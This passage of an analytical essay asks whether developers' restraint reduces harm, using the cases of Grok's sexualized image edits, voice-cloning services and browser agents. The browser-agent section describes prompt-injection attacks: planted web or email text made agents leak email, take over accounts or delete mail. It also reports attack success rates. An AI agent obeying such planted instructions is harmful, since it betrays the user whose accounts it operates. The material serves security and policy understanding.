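A separate analysis by The New York Times (2026) supports the figure from the CCDH, a campaign group. The newspaper took 525,000 images that Grok posted between January 1 and 7 and used one AI model to identify those showing women and another to judge whether they were sexual. Reporters then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper estimated that Grok posted 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, which is broadly in line with the CCDH's 11-day total for women, men and children.

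xAI retreated in steps. On January 9 it limited the feature to paying users, and on January 14 it added technical barriers to undressing real people. It also blocked the feature in places where it was illegal. The separate Grok app reportedly went on undressing people after that, according to Engadget, and the IWF had found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

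AFP reported that several countries had banned Grok. The British government pressed X to "ensure full compliance with UK law", as quoted in Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*.

Grok appears to have increased the number of sexualized images people made, which is evidence against the "someone else will ship it anyway" argument for this kind of image. Anyone who wanted such pictures could already make them, because Stable Diffusion had been public for more than three years and nudify apps were easy to find. Yet people used Grok to produce about 270,000 a day. Some of these would have come from other tools, and some belonged to a craze that would have faded anyway, but most of the users had probably not been making such pictures before December 28.

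Grok was free at first, was built into a social network people already had open, and needed only a line of text. Those conveniences seem to have mattered more than the capability itself. The other large developers' refusals had been preventing a lot of casual abuse by their own users, but they did not protect the women on X once xAI allowed what those developers refused.

### Measuring displacement

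The figures for Grok suggest that displacement had been low among casual users, but they don't measure what share of refused requests people take elsewhere. The CCDH counted what Grok produced while the feature was widely available, and the IWF counts what its analysts find. To measure displacement, researchers would have to follow users from one service to another, or count images at the rival services before and after one of them changed its rules.

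xAI's restrictions in January 2026 offered a good opportunity for such a study. Researchers could have compared the number of sexualized images on X, in the Grok app and at the nudify services in the weeks before and after. But they need access to the platforms, and X has not been helpful. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by his organization, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-generated sexual images on the platform. He adds that the problem there went much further than Grok. One post he quotes asked readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbor without clothes. If other posts on X were pointing users to substitutes, people who lost access to Grok's feature would not have had far to go.

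In May 2025, Mr. Deepfakes, then the best-known website for sexual deepfakes, closed after a service provider cut it off. The same month, Civitai, a site where people share customized image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Both changes made such material harder for newcomers to find. But people who had already downloaded a model from Civitai could keep using it and pass it on, and the regulars of a closed forum can regroup in private channels. Traffic at a closed site falls to zero whether its users stop or move elsewhere, so measuring how much of the activity survived requires counts at the places where they might have gone.

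### Example, money and law

OpenAI's 2022 ban on face uploads lasted only months before the company replaced it with filters meant to catch harmful edits. Its ban on sexual images, set the same year, lasted longer. By the end of 2025, refusing to edit photos to undress real people was normal enough among large developers that Grok caused an international scandal by doing it.

More than three years of refusals by rivals did not persuade xAI to refuse as well, though. Only sixteen days of public anger, bans and government pressure led it to add restrictions. The law also shaped those restrictions, since xAI cut off the feature in places where it was illegal. The other companies' refusals may have helped indirectly, because regulators could point to their products as proof that a chatbot need not have such a feature.

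Payment companies and other suppliers can put pressure on a site without waiting for a legislature. Civitai depended on card payments and Mr. Deepfakes on its service provider, and the pressure worked quickly on both sites, although other developers' restraint had not influenced them. This method only works on organizations that need suppliers, so it does not affect someone who runs Stable Diffusion on a home computer.

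Lawmakers have mostly targeted the people who make or spread the images. After the abuse in its schools, South Korea made it a crime even to possess or view sexual deepfakes and raised the maximum sentence for creating and sharing them to seven years. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but gave them a year to comply, so the requirement was not yet in force when Grok was producing large numbers of these images on X.

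Some newer proposals target the models themselves, so they could apply to offenders whom developers of hosted models can't stop. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a British bill that would make it an offense to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI model designed to generate child sexual abuse images. The bill was close to becoming law in March 2026, and the EU was negotiating similar rules. No US federal law explicitly covered such models, although prosecutors could charge people with producing the images.

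A possession offense applies to a file on someone's own computer, where a developer's refusal has no effect. Police still have to find the file, and the IWF warns that much of this activity takes place offline or over encrypted networks. The British government has moved to let designated bodies such as the IWF test AI models for this kind of misuse. For an open-weight model, such a test is useful mainly before release, while the developer can still fix any problems.

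## Voice cloning: OpenAI's Voice Engine and the services already on sale

It is harder to argue that restraint limits risk for voice cloning than for text or images, because OpenAI had almost no lead over its competitors. With DALL-E 2, it had about four months before anyone could download a rival. It built Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, in late 2022, and the startup ElevenLabs opened a cloning service to the public in January 2023. When OpenAI announced Voice Engine in March 2024, people had been able to buy cloned voices for more than a year. OpenAI held the model back anyway, and in late 2026 it still lets only approved customers copy a voice from a recording.

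### From fifteen seconds of speech to a voice

Companies used to make a synthetic voice by recording a speaker at length and training a model on the recordings. Microsoft still sells this service to firms that want a distinctive voice for their brand. Voice Engine doesn't need training on the individual speaker. OpenAI trained it on paired recordings and transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most likely make when reading a text aloud, across different voices, accents and speaking styles.

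A user then gives the model a 15-second sample and a new text. OpenAI describes the process as diffusion, in which the model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until the result sounds like the person in the sample reading the text. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion make pictures in much the same way. Cloning is quick and cheap because the model doesn't need retraining, and 15 seconds of someone's speech is easy to find if they have ever posted a video.

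Voice Engine can read text in a stock voice or in anyone's, depending on the sample it is given. OpenAI had been selling speech from it since November 2023, in six preset voices, each copied from a professional actor's 15-second recording. Willison (2024), who had built a tool on that product, was surprised to learn this. So OpenAI withheld the option of supplying one's own recording, not the model itself, and it could do so only because it hosts the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight voice model can give it any recording.

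### What OpenAI opened, and when

Voice Engine first reached the public in September 2023, as the voice of ChatGPT. Late that year OpenAI began testing custom voices with a few partners. According to BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), the company planned to offer custom voices on March 7, 2024 to 100 developers whose apps had a social benefit or used the technology responsibly, and it had already set prices. It postponed the launch, and on March 29 it published a description of the model without letting anyone sign up.

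OpenAI mentioned the coming US election in its announcement, and a fake call in President Biden's voice had made the news two months before. Either could explain the postponement. The 100 vetted developers in the dropped plan would have added very little to a market that was open to everyone.

Partners with access had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not build anything that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored how partners used the model. One partner wanted to translate videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and another was building a communication app for people who cannot speak. OpenAI reported that doctors at a Rhode Island health system used audio from a video a young patient had recorded for a school project to restore her voice after a brain tumor took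 her fluent speech.

Restraint means losing such uses, and the displacement formula leaves out that loss. The loss was probably small here, though, because a hospital that OpenAI turned away could have bought a similar service from another company. The benefit of restraint was small for the same reason.

OpenAI had to renew the restriction with each new model. GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, could produce speech without Voice Engine, and OpenAI limited it to preset voices too. The Decoder reported that in early 2025 the company's new speech models for developers still had only preset voices, although OpenAI planned to allow custom ones. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to Custom Voices, which OpenAI still restricted to "eligible customers" for safety reasons.

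In late 2026 those customers must go through OpenAI's sales team. To copy a voice, they submit two recordings. In the first, the speaker reads a fixed sentence, available in 16 languages, saying that the voice is theirs and that they consent to OpenAI making a synthetic version. The second is the sample to copy, which can be at most a minute long. The system rejects the request if the two voices don't match or the speaker departs from the script. An organization can create at most 20 voices this way.

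OpenAI has been much less restrictive with invented voices. In October it let every API customer create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with an American accent, according to its changelog. Users may not request the voice of a named person or a child. A fraudster can't use an invented voice to impersonate someone's grandson, but can use one to pose as a bank employee.

### Voicebox, VALL-E 2 and what people could already get

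Two larger companies withheld voice models as well. In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, which could match a voice from a two-second sample, but kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. That was unusual for Meta, which published the weights of its Llama language models. A year later Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E 2, which needed a sample of about three seconds, and reported that its speech was as good as human speech on two standard tests. Microsoft called it purely a research project and had no plans to put it into a product.

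Yet Microsoft sells a similar product, "personal voice", which copies a customer's voice from a short sample. The business that uses it must file a recording of the speaker's consent with Microsoft. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* also lists voice replication as an option for its Gemini 3.8 speech models. Microsoft therefore held back one research system, not voice cloning in general, and counting withheld models will overestimate how much the big labs held back.

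Criminals were using cloned voices well before any of these systems existed. Senator Maggie Hassan lists several early cases in letters published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). In 2019 a manager at a British energy company wired more than $240,000 abroad after criminals used a clone of his boss's voice to order the transfer. In 2020 a bank manager in Hong Kong authorized $35 million in transfers after criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a client.

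These were targeted crimes against rich victims. In the following years, cloning became available to everybody. Tortoise, a free program that could imitate a speaker from a few short clips, came out in the spring of 2022, some months before OpenAI built Voice Engine. Tortoise was slow, but ElevenLabs was fast and needed no technical skill. Within days of its launch, users of the forum 4chan were using it to make celebrities' voices read out abuse, and ElevenLabs restricted cloning to paying customers.

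By the spring of 2024, many voice-cloning tools were on the market. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024) tested six popular ones, including ElevenLabs, Speechify and Descript, by asking them to produce false statements about elections in politicians' voices. The tools produced convincing clones in 80 percent of the tests. The Center campaigns for stricter rules, and nobody seems to have compared these tools directly with Voice Engine, but they were clearly good enough for fraud or political pranks.

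Free models have kept up with the paid services. *Clone Your Voice*, a tutorial for programmers by Devs, shows how to copy one's own voice from 30 seconds of audio with Chatterbox, an open-source model that runs on a laptop. Devs recommends it partly because the recording never leaves the user's machine, which protects privacy but also means that no company can check whose voice it is. Cloned voices can now be used in live conversation too. According to Hassan's letters, researchers at the security firm NCC Group found in September 2025 that people with limited money and skill could convert their own speech into someone else's voice in real time.

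### Six services and a checkbox

OpenAI argued in 2024 that any broad release should include a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part and a "no-go" list of prominent people whose voices the service refuses to copy. A year later, Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, examined companies' safeguards in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio on Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify.

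Four of the six services let the researchers clone a voice after they ticked a box, or made a similar statement, to confirm that they had the legal right to copy it. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) lists the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Resemble AI required audio recorded on the spot instead of an uploaded file, and Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. NBC Miami called Descript's safeguard the only somewhat effective one of the six, and the researchers did not consider either check foolproof.

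Descript, like Speechify, Lovo and PlayHT, asked for only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn, who covered the test for The Register.

Whether a safeguard helps depends on the victim:

- A spoken consent check can protect anyone, because it works before the clone exists. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a strict version, in which the speaker names the model and reads a new sentence straight into a microphone. The company concedes that this isn't foolproof.
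- A no-go list protects politicians and celebrities. It does nothing for a private person whose voice a scammer wants to use on their parents.
- Filters that look for fraudulent scripts can stop a clone from being put to use, but an urgent plea for money may look just like a line from a play.
- Identity checks, account records and watermarks mostly help afterwards, when investigators have a recording and want to know who made it. A grandmother on the telephone can't inspect a watermark.

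Some of the four companies have since strengthened their safeguards. ElevenLabs' *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes a no-go list, automatic moderation, tracing of audio to the account that made it, and a check that compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a script. It does not specify which of the company's cloning products use the live check. ElevenLabs has also begun adding Google DeepMind's watermark to its audio, and since 2023 it has offered a free tool for checking whether a recording came from its service.

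Speechify tightened its consent checks later and more abruptly. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused the company of relying on a checkbox that verified nothing. The testers had cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure, using a product that cost $19 a month. Fifty-eight days after the date on the complaint, Speechify stopped accepting unverified consent through its developer interface. The speaker now has to read aloud a phrase that Speechify issues, and the company checks the words and compares the voice with the sample.

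Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* says the company gave developers much less than its usual 12 months' notice because cloning a voice without checking for consent was a "safety liability". The tests in the complaint covered the company's consumer products rather than the developer interface, and voices cloned under the old rules still work. But the consent check is a real improvement, and a hosted provider could impose it on all its developers on the same day.

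### The Biden robocall

A cloned voice can rarely be traced to the tool that made it. The best-documented exception is a call that thousands of people in New Hampshire received in January 2024, just before the state's presidential primary. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician to make the recording. The magician told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar.

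Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic speech, analyzed the recording and concluded that the voice had most likely come from ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible, but only after outsiders had flagged the recording and voters had received the call. This is roughly what one can expect from a hosted provider that lets customers sign up easily.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone calls, fined Kramer $6 million. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all counts in June 2025. The authorities punished Kramer, who commissioned the recording, and the company that transmitted it, but not the company whose tool produced it.

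OpenAI's restraint made no difference in this case. Voice Engine had existed for more than a year by then, and OpenAI had let only a few partners clone voices with it, but a magician with no particular expertise made the clone without it. This kind of cloning was still possible after the publicity. When the Consumer Federation of America tested Speechify two and a half years later, it got a clone of Biden to repeat the same message.

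### Counting the fraud

A 2025 paper by Barrington, Cooper and Farid, which Hassan's letters quote, concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to spot voice clones. A study by Nadine Lavan and colleagues the same year compared recordings of real people with clones of specific voices and with artificial voices that had no human original. Volunteers found it hard to tell the clones from real speakers. Some computer-generated faces seem more human than real ones, but the study found no such effect for voice clones. Listeners rated the artificial voices as more dominant than the human ones.

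In both studies, participants heard short recordings and knew that some voices might be fake. A frightened parent on a bad phone line is presumably easier to fool.

Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors of all kinds in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to FTC figures in the Consumer Federation of America's complaint. Reported losses to people posing as government officials rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025, according to the FBI. The FBI also counted $893 million in losses to scams involving AI in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

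None of these figures measures voice cloning. Impostor scams also include text messages and phone calls in which the scammer uses his own voice. The FBI's count of AI scams is narrower, but it can include fake videos, pictures and chatbots. Both agencies also depend on reports from victims, who often don't report a crime and may be wrong about how it worked. If people can't recognize a cloned voice, some will mistake one for a real person, and others will blame AI when the caller was a stranger pretending to cry, a trick that fooled grandparents long before voice models existed.

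Even a victim who correctly suspects a cloned voice cannot tell which service made it. Usually no recording survives, and even when one does, a watermark helps only if the service added one. In one case Hassan describes, a New York man went to prison for taking around $20,000 from three New Hampshire families who believed they had heard their relatives' voices, but she does not name any tool.

To get better numbers, Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED in April 2026 how many unauthorized cloning attempts they had detected and how many they had caught before the clone was made. ElevenLabs replied with a general statement about its safeguards, and the other three companies did not immediately respond, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026). Full answers would help a good deal, but they would not cover people who run free models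 at home.

The fraud figures can't show whether OpenAI's restraint prevented any crime. It probably prevented few crimes, because professional fraudsters had cheap alternatives and good reason to avoid a company that monitored its users. The better argument for restraint is that people who wouldn't look for a cloning tool might well have used one built into ChatGPT. BGR worried that the average person would think it fun to clone a friend, and pointed to the flood of deepfakes that followed the release of a new image generator in ChatGPT. The rush to use Grok's undressing feature supports this worry.

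### Voice checks at banks

In March 2024 OpenAI called for an end to voice authentication for bank accounts. Some banks identify callers by comparing their voice with a stored recording or model of the customer's voice, called a voiceprint. A good enough clone can pass this check, so the request was sensible. Replacing voice authentication is also the closest this case comes to a defense that could have been completed while a developer held back its product.

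But a Vice reporter had already used an artificial voice to get into a bank account in February 2023, 13 months before OpenAI's appeal. The BBC beat banks' voice checks with a clone in November 2024, eight months after the appeal. In July 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint, which he found terrifying. Hassan's letters of April 2026 describe the weakness as current.

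It is unclear how many banks have dropped voiceprints or added a second check since 2024, and these demonstrations could only expose the banks that hadn't. They do show that some banks had still not acted a year or more after a leading lab's public warning. Politicians had given regulators similar warnings. In an undated letter, the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*, several senators asked the US consumer finance regulator to act on voice cloning and noted that victims often can't get their money back.

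OpenAI could have given the same warning while selling custom voices. Giving up revenue by holding the product back may have made the warning more credible. But the delay itself did not protect the banks, because thieves could use other companies' voice clones.

### Consent checks and the law

By late 2026, several providers were asking for the kind of consent that OpenAI had recommended in 2024. There is a little direct evidence that OpenAI shaped the discussion. CereProc, a speech company with over two decades in the business, responded to OpenAI's announcement with *Navigating the Future of Synthetic Speech*, which compared the company's practices with OpenAI's four proposals for society. The response shows that CereProc paid attention to the proposals more than that they influenced it, since the company aimed to show that it already complied.

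For the companies that changed most, other explanations fit better than OpenAI's example. Speechify made spoken consent compulsory for developers two and a half years after OpenAI's example became public, but only five months after the senator's letter and two months after the draft complaint. ElevenLabs and OpenAI have both used the term "no-go voices", but either company could have borrowed it from the other. Descript was already using a spoken statement when Consumer Reports ran its test, but the four companies that used a checkbox had not followed its example.

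OpenAI might have had more influence by selling a careful product than by withholding one. Its absence left customers to companies that mostly let them tick a box to say they had the speaker's consent, a practice that would have been harder to defend if a large competitor had a working consent check. However, Microsoft's consent requirement doesn't seem to have had that effect, and a launch by OpenAI would have brought voice cloning to many more people.

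Lawmakers had begun to act on voice cloning before OpenAI's announcement. In November 2023 two US senators pressed the FTC and the FCC on cloning scams, after a man in Minnesota got a call in what sounded like the voice of his son, a Marine deployed abroad (Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar, *Klobuchar, Collins Call on FTC, FCC to Address Rise in AI Voice*, 2023). In February 2024, weeks after the Biden robocall, the FCC ruled that existing limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices against unauthorized copying, eight days before OpenAI published its preview. OpenAI had been showing its prototype to senior policymakers since the summer of 2023, so it may have had some effect in private, but the robocall and musicians' fears are more obvious causes of the FCC ruling and the Tennessee law.

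National rules have been slower. When Consumer Reports' *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025) appeared, the FTC had still not finalized a rule against impersonating individuals. In April 2026, several bills on deepfakes and impersonation were before Congress, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, thinks some companies may already be breaking general consumer protection law. She acknowledged to Claburn that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but thought it was still worth pushing American companies to do better. That does seem worthwhile against the many abusers who will use whatever tool is easiest.

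More than 80 performers, including Nicola Coughlan and Hugh Bonneville, backed a British campaign for legal protection in August 2026, according to The News International's *Hollywood stars back UK campaign against AI voice cloning* (2026). The campaign, Save Our Voices Now, wants everyone to own their voice as intellectual property. It also wants AI developers to have to prove consent on any platform that serves British users, wherever the company is based. If this became law, a checkbox would hardly be enough proof, though OpenAI's two recordings might be. Rivals could then no longer win customers by asking for less proof of consent.

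## Browser agents: delayed launches, startups and open-source tools

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and buys on a user's behalf. The user sets a task, such as buying the ingredients for a soup. Software sends the model a picture or the text of the current page, the model picks one action, such as a click or a few typed words, and the software performs it. This repeats with the updated page until the model signals that the task is done.

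In every round, the model reads the user's request and the contents of the page together, and nothing reliably marks which words are instructions. Suppose the recipe page includes a line telling AI assistants to buy 40 lemons. A human shopper would ignore it, but an agent may put 40 lemons in the cart. The planted line is a *prompt injection*, which is text in a web page, email or file that an AI agent mistakes for its user's instructions. A real attacker would more likely try to steal passwords or money, and the agent often works in a browser where the user is already logged in to email and other accounts.

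A fraudster with a cloned voice harms somebody else and uses whichever tool lets him, whereas the victim of an attack on a browser agent is usually the customer who chose the product. The attacker plants text on the web and waits for any agent to read it, so he doesn't need access to an agent himself. A developer that withholds its agent therefore only protects its own customers, and they lose that protection if they switch to a less secure agent. Switching harms them and anyone whose messages or files are in their accounts.

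### From Claude's beta to ChatGPT Atlas

Anthropic moved first among the large labs. On October 22, 2024, it let developers start using Claude to operate a computer, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic warned that text on a screen could hijack Claude and told users to take precautions. In its documentation, it advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data and get their own users' consent.

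Anthropic also argued that its models were still too weak to pose catastrophic risks, and that it was better to address the safety problems of computer use at that stage than to wait and introduce the skill in a far more dangerous model. Claude completed 14.9 percent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer skills on which people score 70 to 75 percent. An agent that fails this often will presumably fail at many of an attacker's tasks too, so the argument has some force, though less as agents improve.

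OpenAI took longer to launch its agent. Landymore, in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, relayed a report by The Information that the company had been among the first to work on agents but was holding its own back because of prompt injection. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude.

OpenAI launched its agent, Operator, on January 23, 2025, 93 days after Anthropic's beta. OpenAI has not revealed when it first had an agent it could have shipped, so the 93 days do not measure how long it waited. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), only American subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan could use it at first. Operator ran in its own remote browser and asked for approval before it placed an order or sent an email. It declined banking transactions, and on email sites it stopped working if the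 user looked at something else.

Some of these safeguards are meant to catch the agent's own mistakes. An agent can do damage without an attacker, as happened later when AI agents broke into real systems during security tests. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that an unprotected version made 13 mistakes on 100 typical tasks. Five were serious or hard to undo, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that having the agent ask for confirmation cut the risk from these mistakes by about 90 percent.

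Google was at least as cautious. In December 2024 it announced Project Mariner, an agent for its Chrome browser, but gave it only to selected testers. When Operator came out, Google and Microsoft both still had their agents in preview, according to ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks*. Google released Mariner to US subscribers on its most expensive plan in May 2025.

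OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT in July 2025, 175 days after its limited launch. In August, Anthropic began testing a Chrome extension with 1,000 subscribers to its Max plan. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* asked for volunteers whose work was neither safety-critical nor otherwise sensitive, which is a more careful way to choose testers than by what they pay. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November and made it generally available on every paid plan about a year after the pilot.

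But Anthropic had been selling the underlying ability to developers since October 2024, so it delayed only a consumer product. OpenAI had similarly offered Voice Engine's preset voices without widely releasing its voice cloning.

The last big launch of 2025 was ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, on October 21, 271 days after Operator. OpenAI offered the browser free to Mac users worldwide and the agent to paying customers (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). The new agent was riskier than Operator in one respect, because it worked in the customer's own browser and could use their logins. OpenAI did not let the agent run code, download files or install extensions. The agent paused on financial sites unless the customer was watching, and customers could run it logged out of all sites.

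OpenAI admitted that its safeguards would not stop every attack. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes the agent's opening screen, which warned that attackers might access the user's data or act as the user on logged-in sites.

OpenAI moved Atlas's agent into ChatGPT's desktop app and planned to shut the browser down on August 9, 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) described the closure as part of cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic.

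### Comet, Browser Use and OpenClaw

People with some programming skill did not have to wait for Operator. Browser Use, an open-source project from late 2024, let them connect a language model of their choice to a browser, and within months tens of thousands of people had bookmarked it on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers can restrict the agent to a list of approved websites, but nobody checks whether they do. The agent's model may well come from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a lab that delays its own agent can still supply the most important part of someone else's.

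In July 2025, about seven weeks before Anthropic's pilot, the AI search company Perplexity gave consumers a substitute when it released Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Like Anthropic, Perplexity began with its highest-paying subscribers. It made Comet free to everyone on October 2, after millions of people had joined the waiting list, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that spread in early 2026, went further than either. It runs on the user's computer, where it can read files, send messages and operate a browser. By early February, more than 100,000 people had bookmarked it on GitHub. Its safeguards depend largely on how each user sets it up. OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, that month, and OpenClaw remained open source.

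Anthropic was testing with 1,000 people while millions were waiting for Comet. Neither that gap nor the number of GitHub bookmarks shows how many people turned to a substitute because a more careful agent was unavailable, and no company has published figures on this. Many of those waiting would have wanted Comet whatever Anthropic did, and people bookmark GitHub projects out of curiosity as well as to use them.

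There is better evidence of the risks Comet's users faced. Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, examined Comet while building its own agent. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed the text of a web page to its model without separating it from the user's instructions. In their demonstration, the user only asked Comet to summarize a Reddit discussion where a stranger had left a comment. Comet followed the instructions in the comment, read the user's email, and gave away enough for the stranger to take over the user's Perplexity account.

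Brave reported a flaw in the Comet browser to Perplexity on July 25, 2025. Perplexity applied an incomplete fix two days later. The flaw seemed to be fixed by August 13, and Brave published its findings on August 20, but it later found that Perplexity had still not fully solved the problem. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes another flaw, which Brave reported on October 1, the day before Perplexity opened Comet to everyone.

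Brave competes with Perplexity and had an interest in finding these flaws, but it published enough detail for others to check them. It also found a similar flaw in Fellou, another startup's browser.

The careful products had flaws too. Willison (2025) recounted that in February 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Operator to leak a private email address from a site where the user was logged in. The difference was partly in how many people were exposed, since only Pro subscribers in one country could use Operator in February, while a flaw in Comet in October could hurt anyone who had downloaded the free browser.

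### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published the longest series of attack success rates for a browser agent. In August 2025 it ran 123 test cases against its Chrome extension in a mode that let Claude act without asking for approval. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer got Claude to delete the user's emails. New safeguards cut the success rate by about half, to 11.2 percent. Willison (2025) called that "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released without complete protection.

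In November, Anthropic reported a much lower rate for Claude Opus 4.5 against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 tries at each test environment. For the Claude Opus 4.8 system card of May 2026, Anthropic had professional testers devise new attacks in more complex web environments. It changed the set of environments again before testing Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026.

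| Date | Model | Test | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude in the Chrome pilot | 123 test cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 tries per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Professional testers' attacks, 129 environments | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Professional testers' attacks, 110 environments | 2.64% | 0% |

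The test became harder between November and May, so the fourfold rise in the fourth column does not show that Claude became easier to hijack. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of November 2025 succeeded 16.7 percent of the time on the newer test. The same model had scored 1.4 percent in November. Anthropic had also changed a few settings, but the harder attacks probably account for most of the difference.

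An attacker's skill can matter more than the model. On one set of 40 coding tasks, an automated attacker succeeded in 9 percent of its attempts against Fable 5.1 without the special safeguards. A version of the attacker trained for longer succeeded in 57 percent against the same model on the same tasks.

Repeating an attack can also make it more likely to succeed. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, but at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. In a restricted coding environment, no attempt against the same model succeeded. Opus 4.8 also fared worse than its 31.5 percent figure when attacks were repeated, with at least one of ten attempts succeeding in 62.8 percent of the environments.

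Testers also choose which attacks to include, which can raise or lower the measured success rate. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 situations in which earlier versions had sometimes failed. Attacks succeeded against the unprotected model in 62 percent of them and against the final one in 23 percent, or about seven of the 31. A random sample of web pages would have given far lower figures. The May 2026 results may instead be too low, because the testers had developed their attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and may have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8.

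Different companies' figures are even harder to compare. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's 31.5 percent with OpenAI's published score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's score measures resistance, so higher is better. It covers known attacks and applies to connections to outside services rather than a browser.

Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* called it nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all possible attacks, zero failures in 129 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3 percent. The scenarios were not random, and attackers will look for ones that nobody tested. None of these figures measures how often criminals have succeeded against real customers.

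The security firm Gray Swan ran the same attacks against several companies' models, using a benchmark it built with British and American government institutes and AI developers. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0 percent of cases, compared with 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24 and 53 percent for most others. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5.1, published these results itself. The benchmark covers coding, software tools and computer use, but not browser agents as such.

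These rates allow a rough use of the displacement formula, in which withholding a product backfires when the share of uses that move, d, exceeds h/k. If harm is proportional to the attack rates, h/k is 1.0/9.2, or about 11 percent, for someone who moves from Fable 5.1 to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 2 and 4 percent for most of the other models. By this estimate, withdrawing Anthropic's agent in September 2026 would have increased the number of successful attacks even if only a small share of users had moved to rivals.

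By the same formula, the case for restraint would have been much stronger in August 2025, when attacks on Claude in Chrome still succeeded in one test in nine. Nobody has published a comparable rate for Comet from that time, but if attacks on it had succeeded twice as often, withholding Claude in Chrome would have done harm only if more than half its users had switched to Comet. Withholding a product has less benefit as its developer's defenses improve.

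### Whether waiting produced the defenses

The main argument against waiting is that a company learns to defend an agent by letting people use it. When Anthropic announced the Chrome pilot, it argued that internal tests can't reproduce everything people do in a browser, every site they visit or every form that malicious text takes in practice. OpenAI gave a similar reason for launching Operator on a small scale.

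Anthropic's safeguards did improve greatly during the three-month pilot. When Anthropic ran the same automated attacker against the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 10.7 percent of the time with the old safeguards and 2.0 percent with the new ones.

It is less clear that the 1,000 testers made it possible. Anthropic credited training Claude on simulated web pages that contained injections, better classifiers to scan incoming text, and expert testers who searched for weaknesses. A company could do most of that without customers. By the general release, Anthropic was also training Claude on attacks found through real-world monitoring, but it has not said how many came from monitoring and how many from its own attackers.

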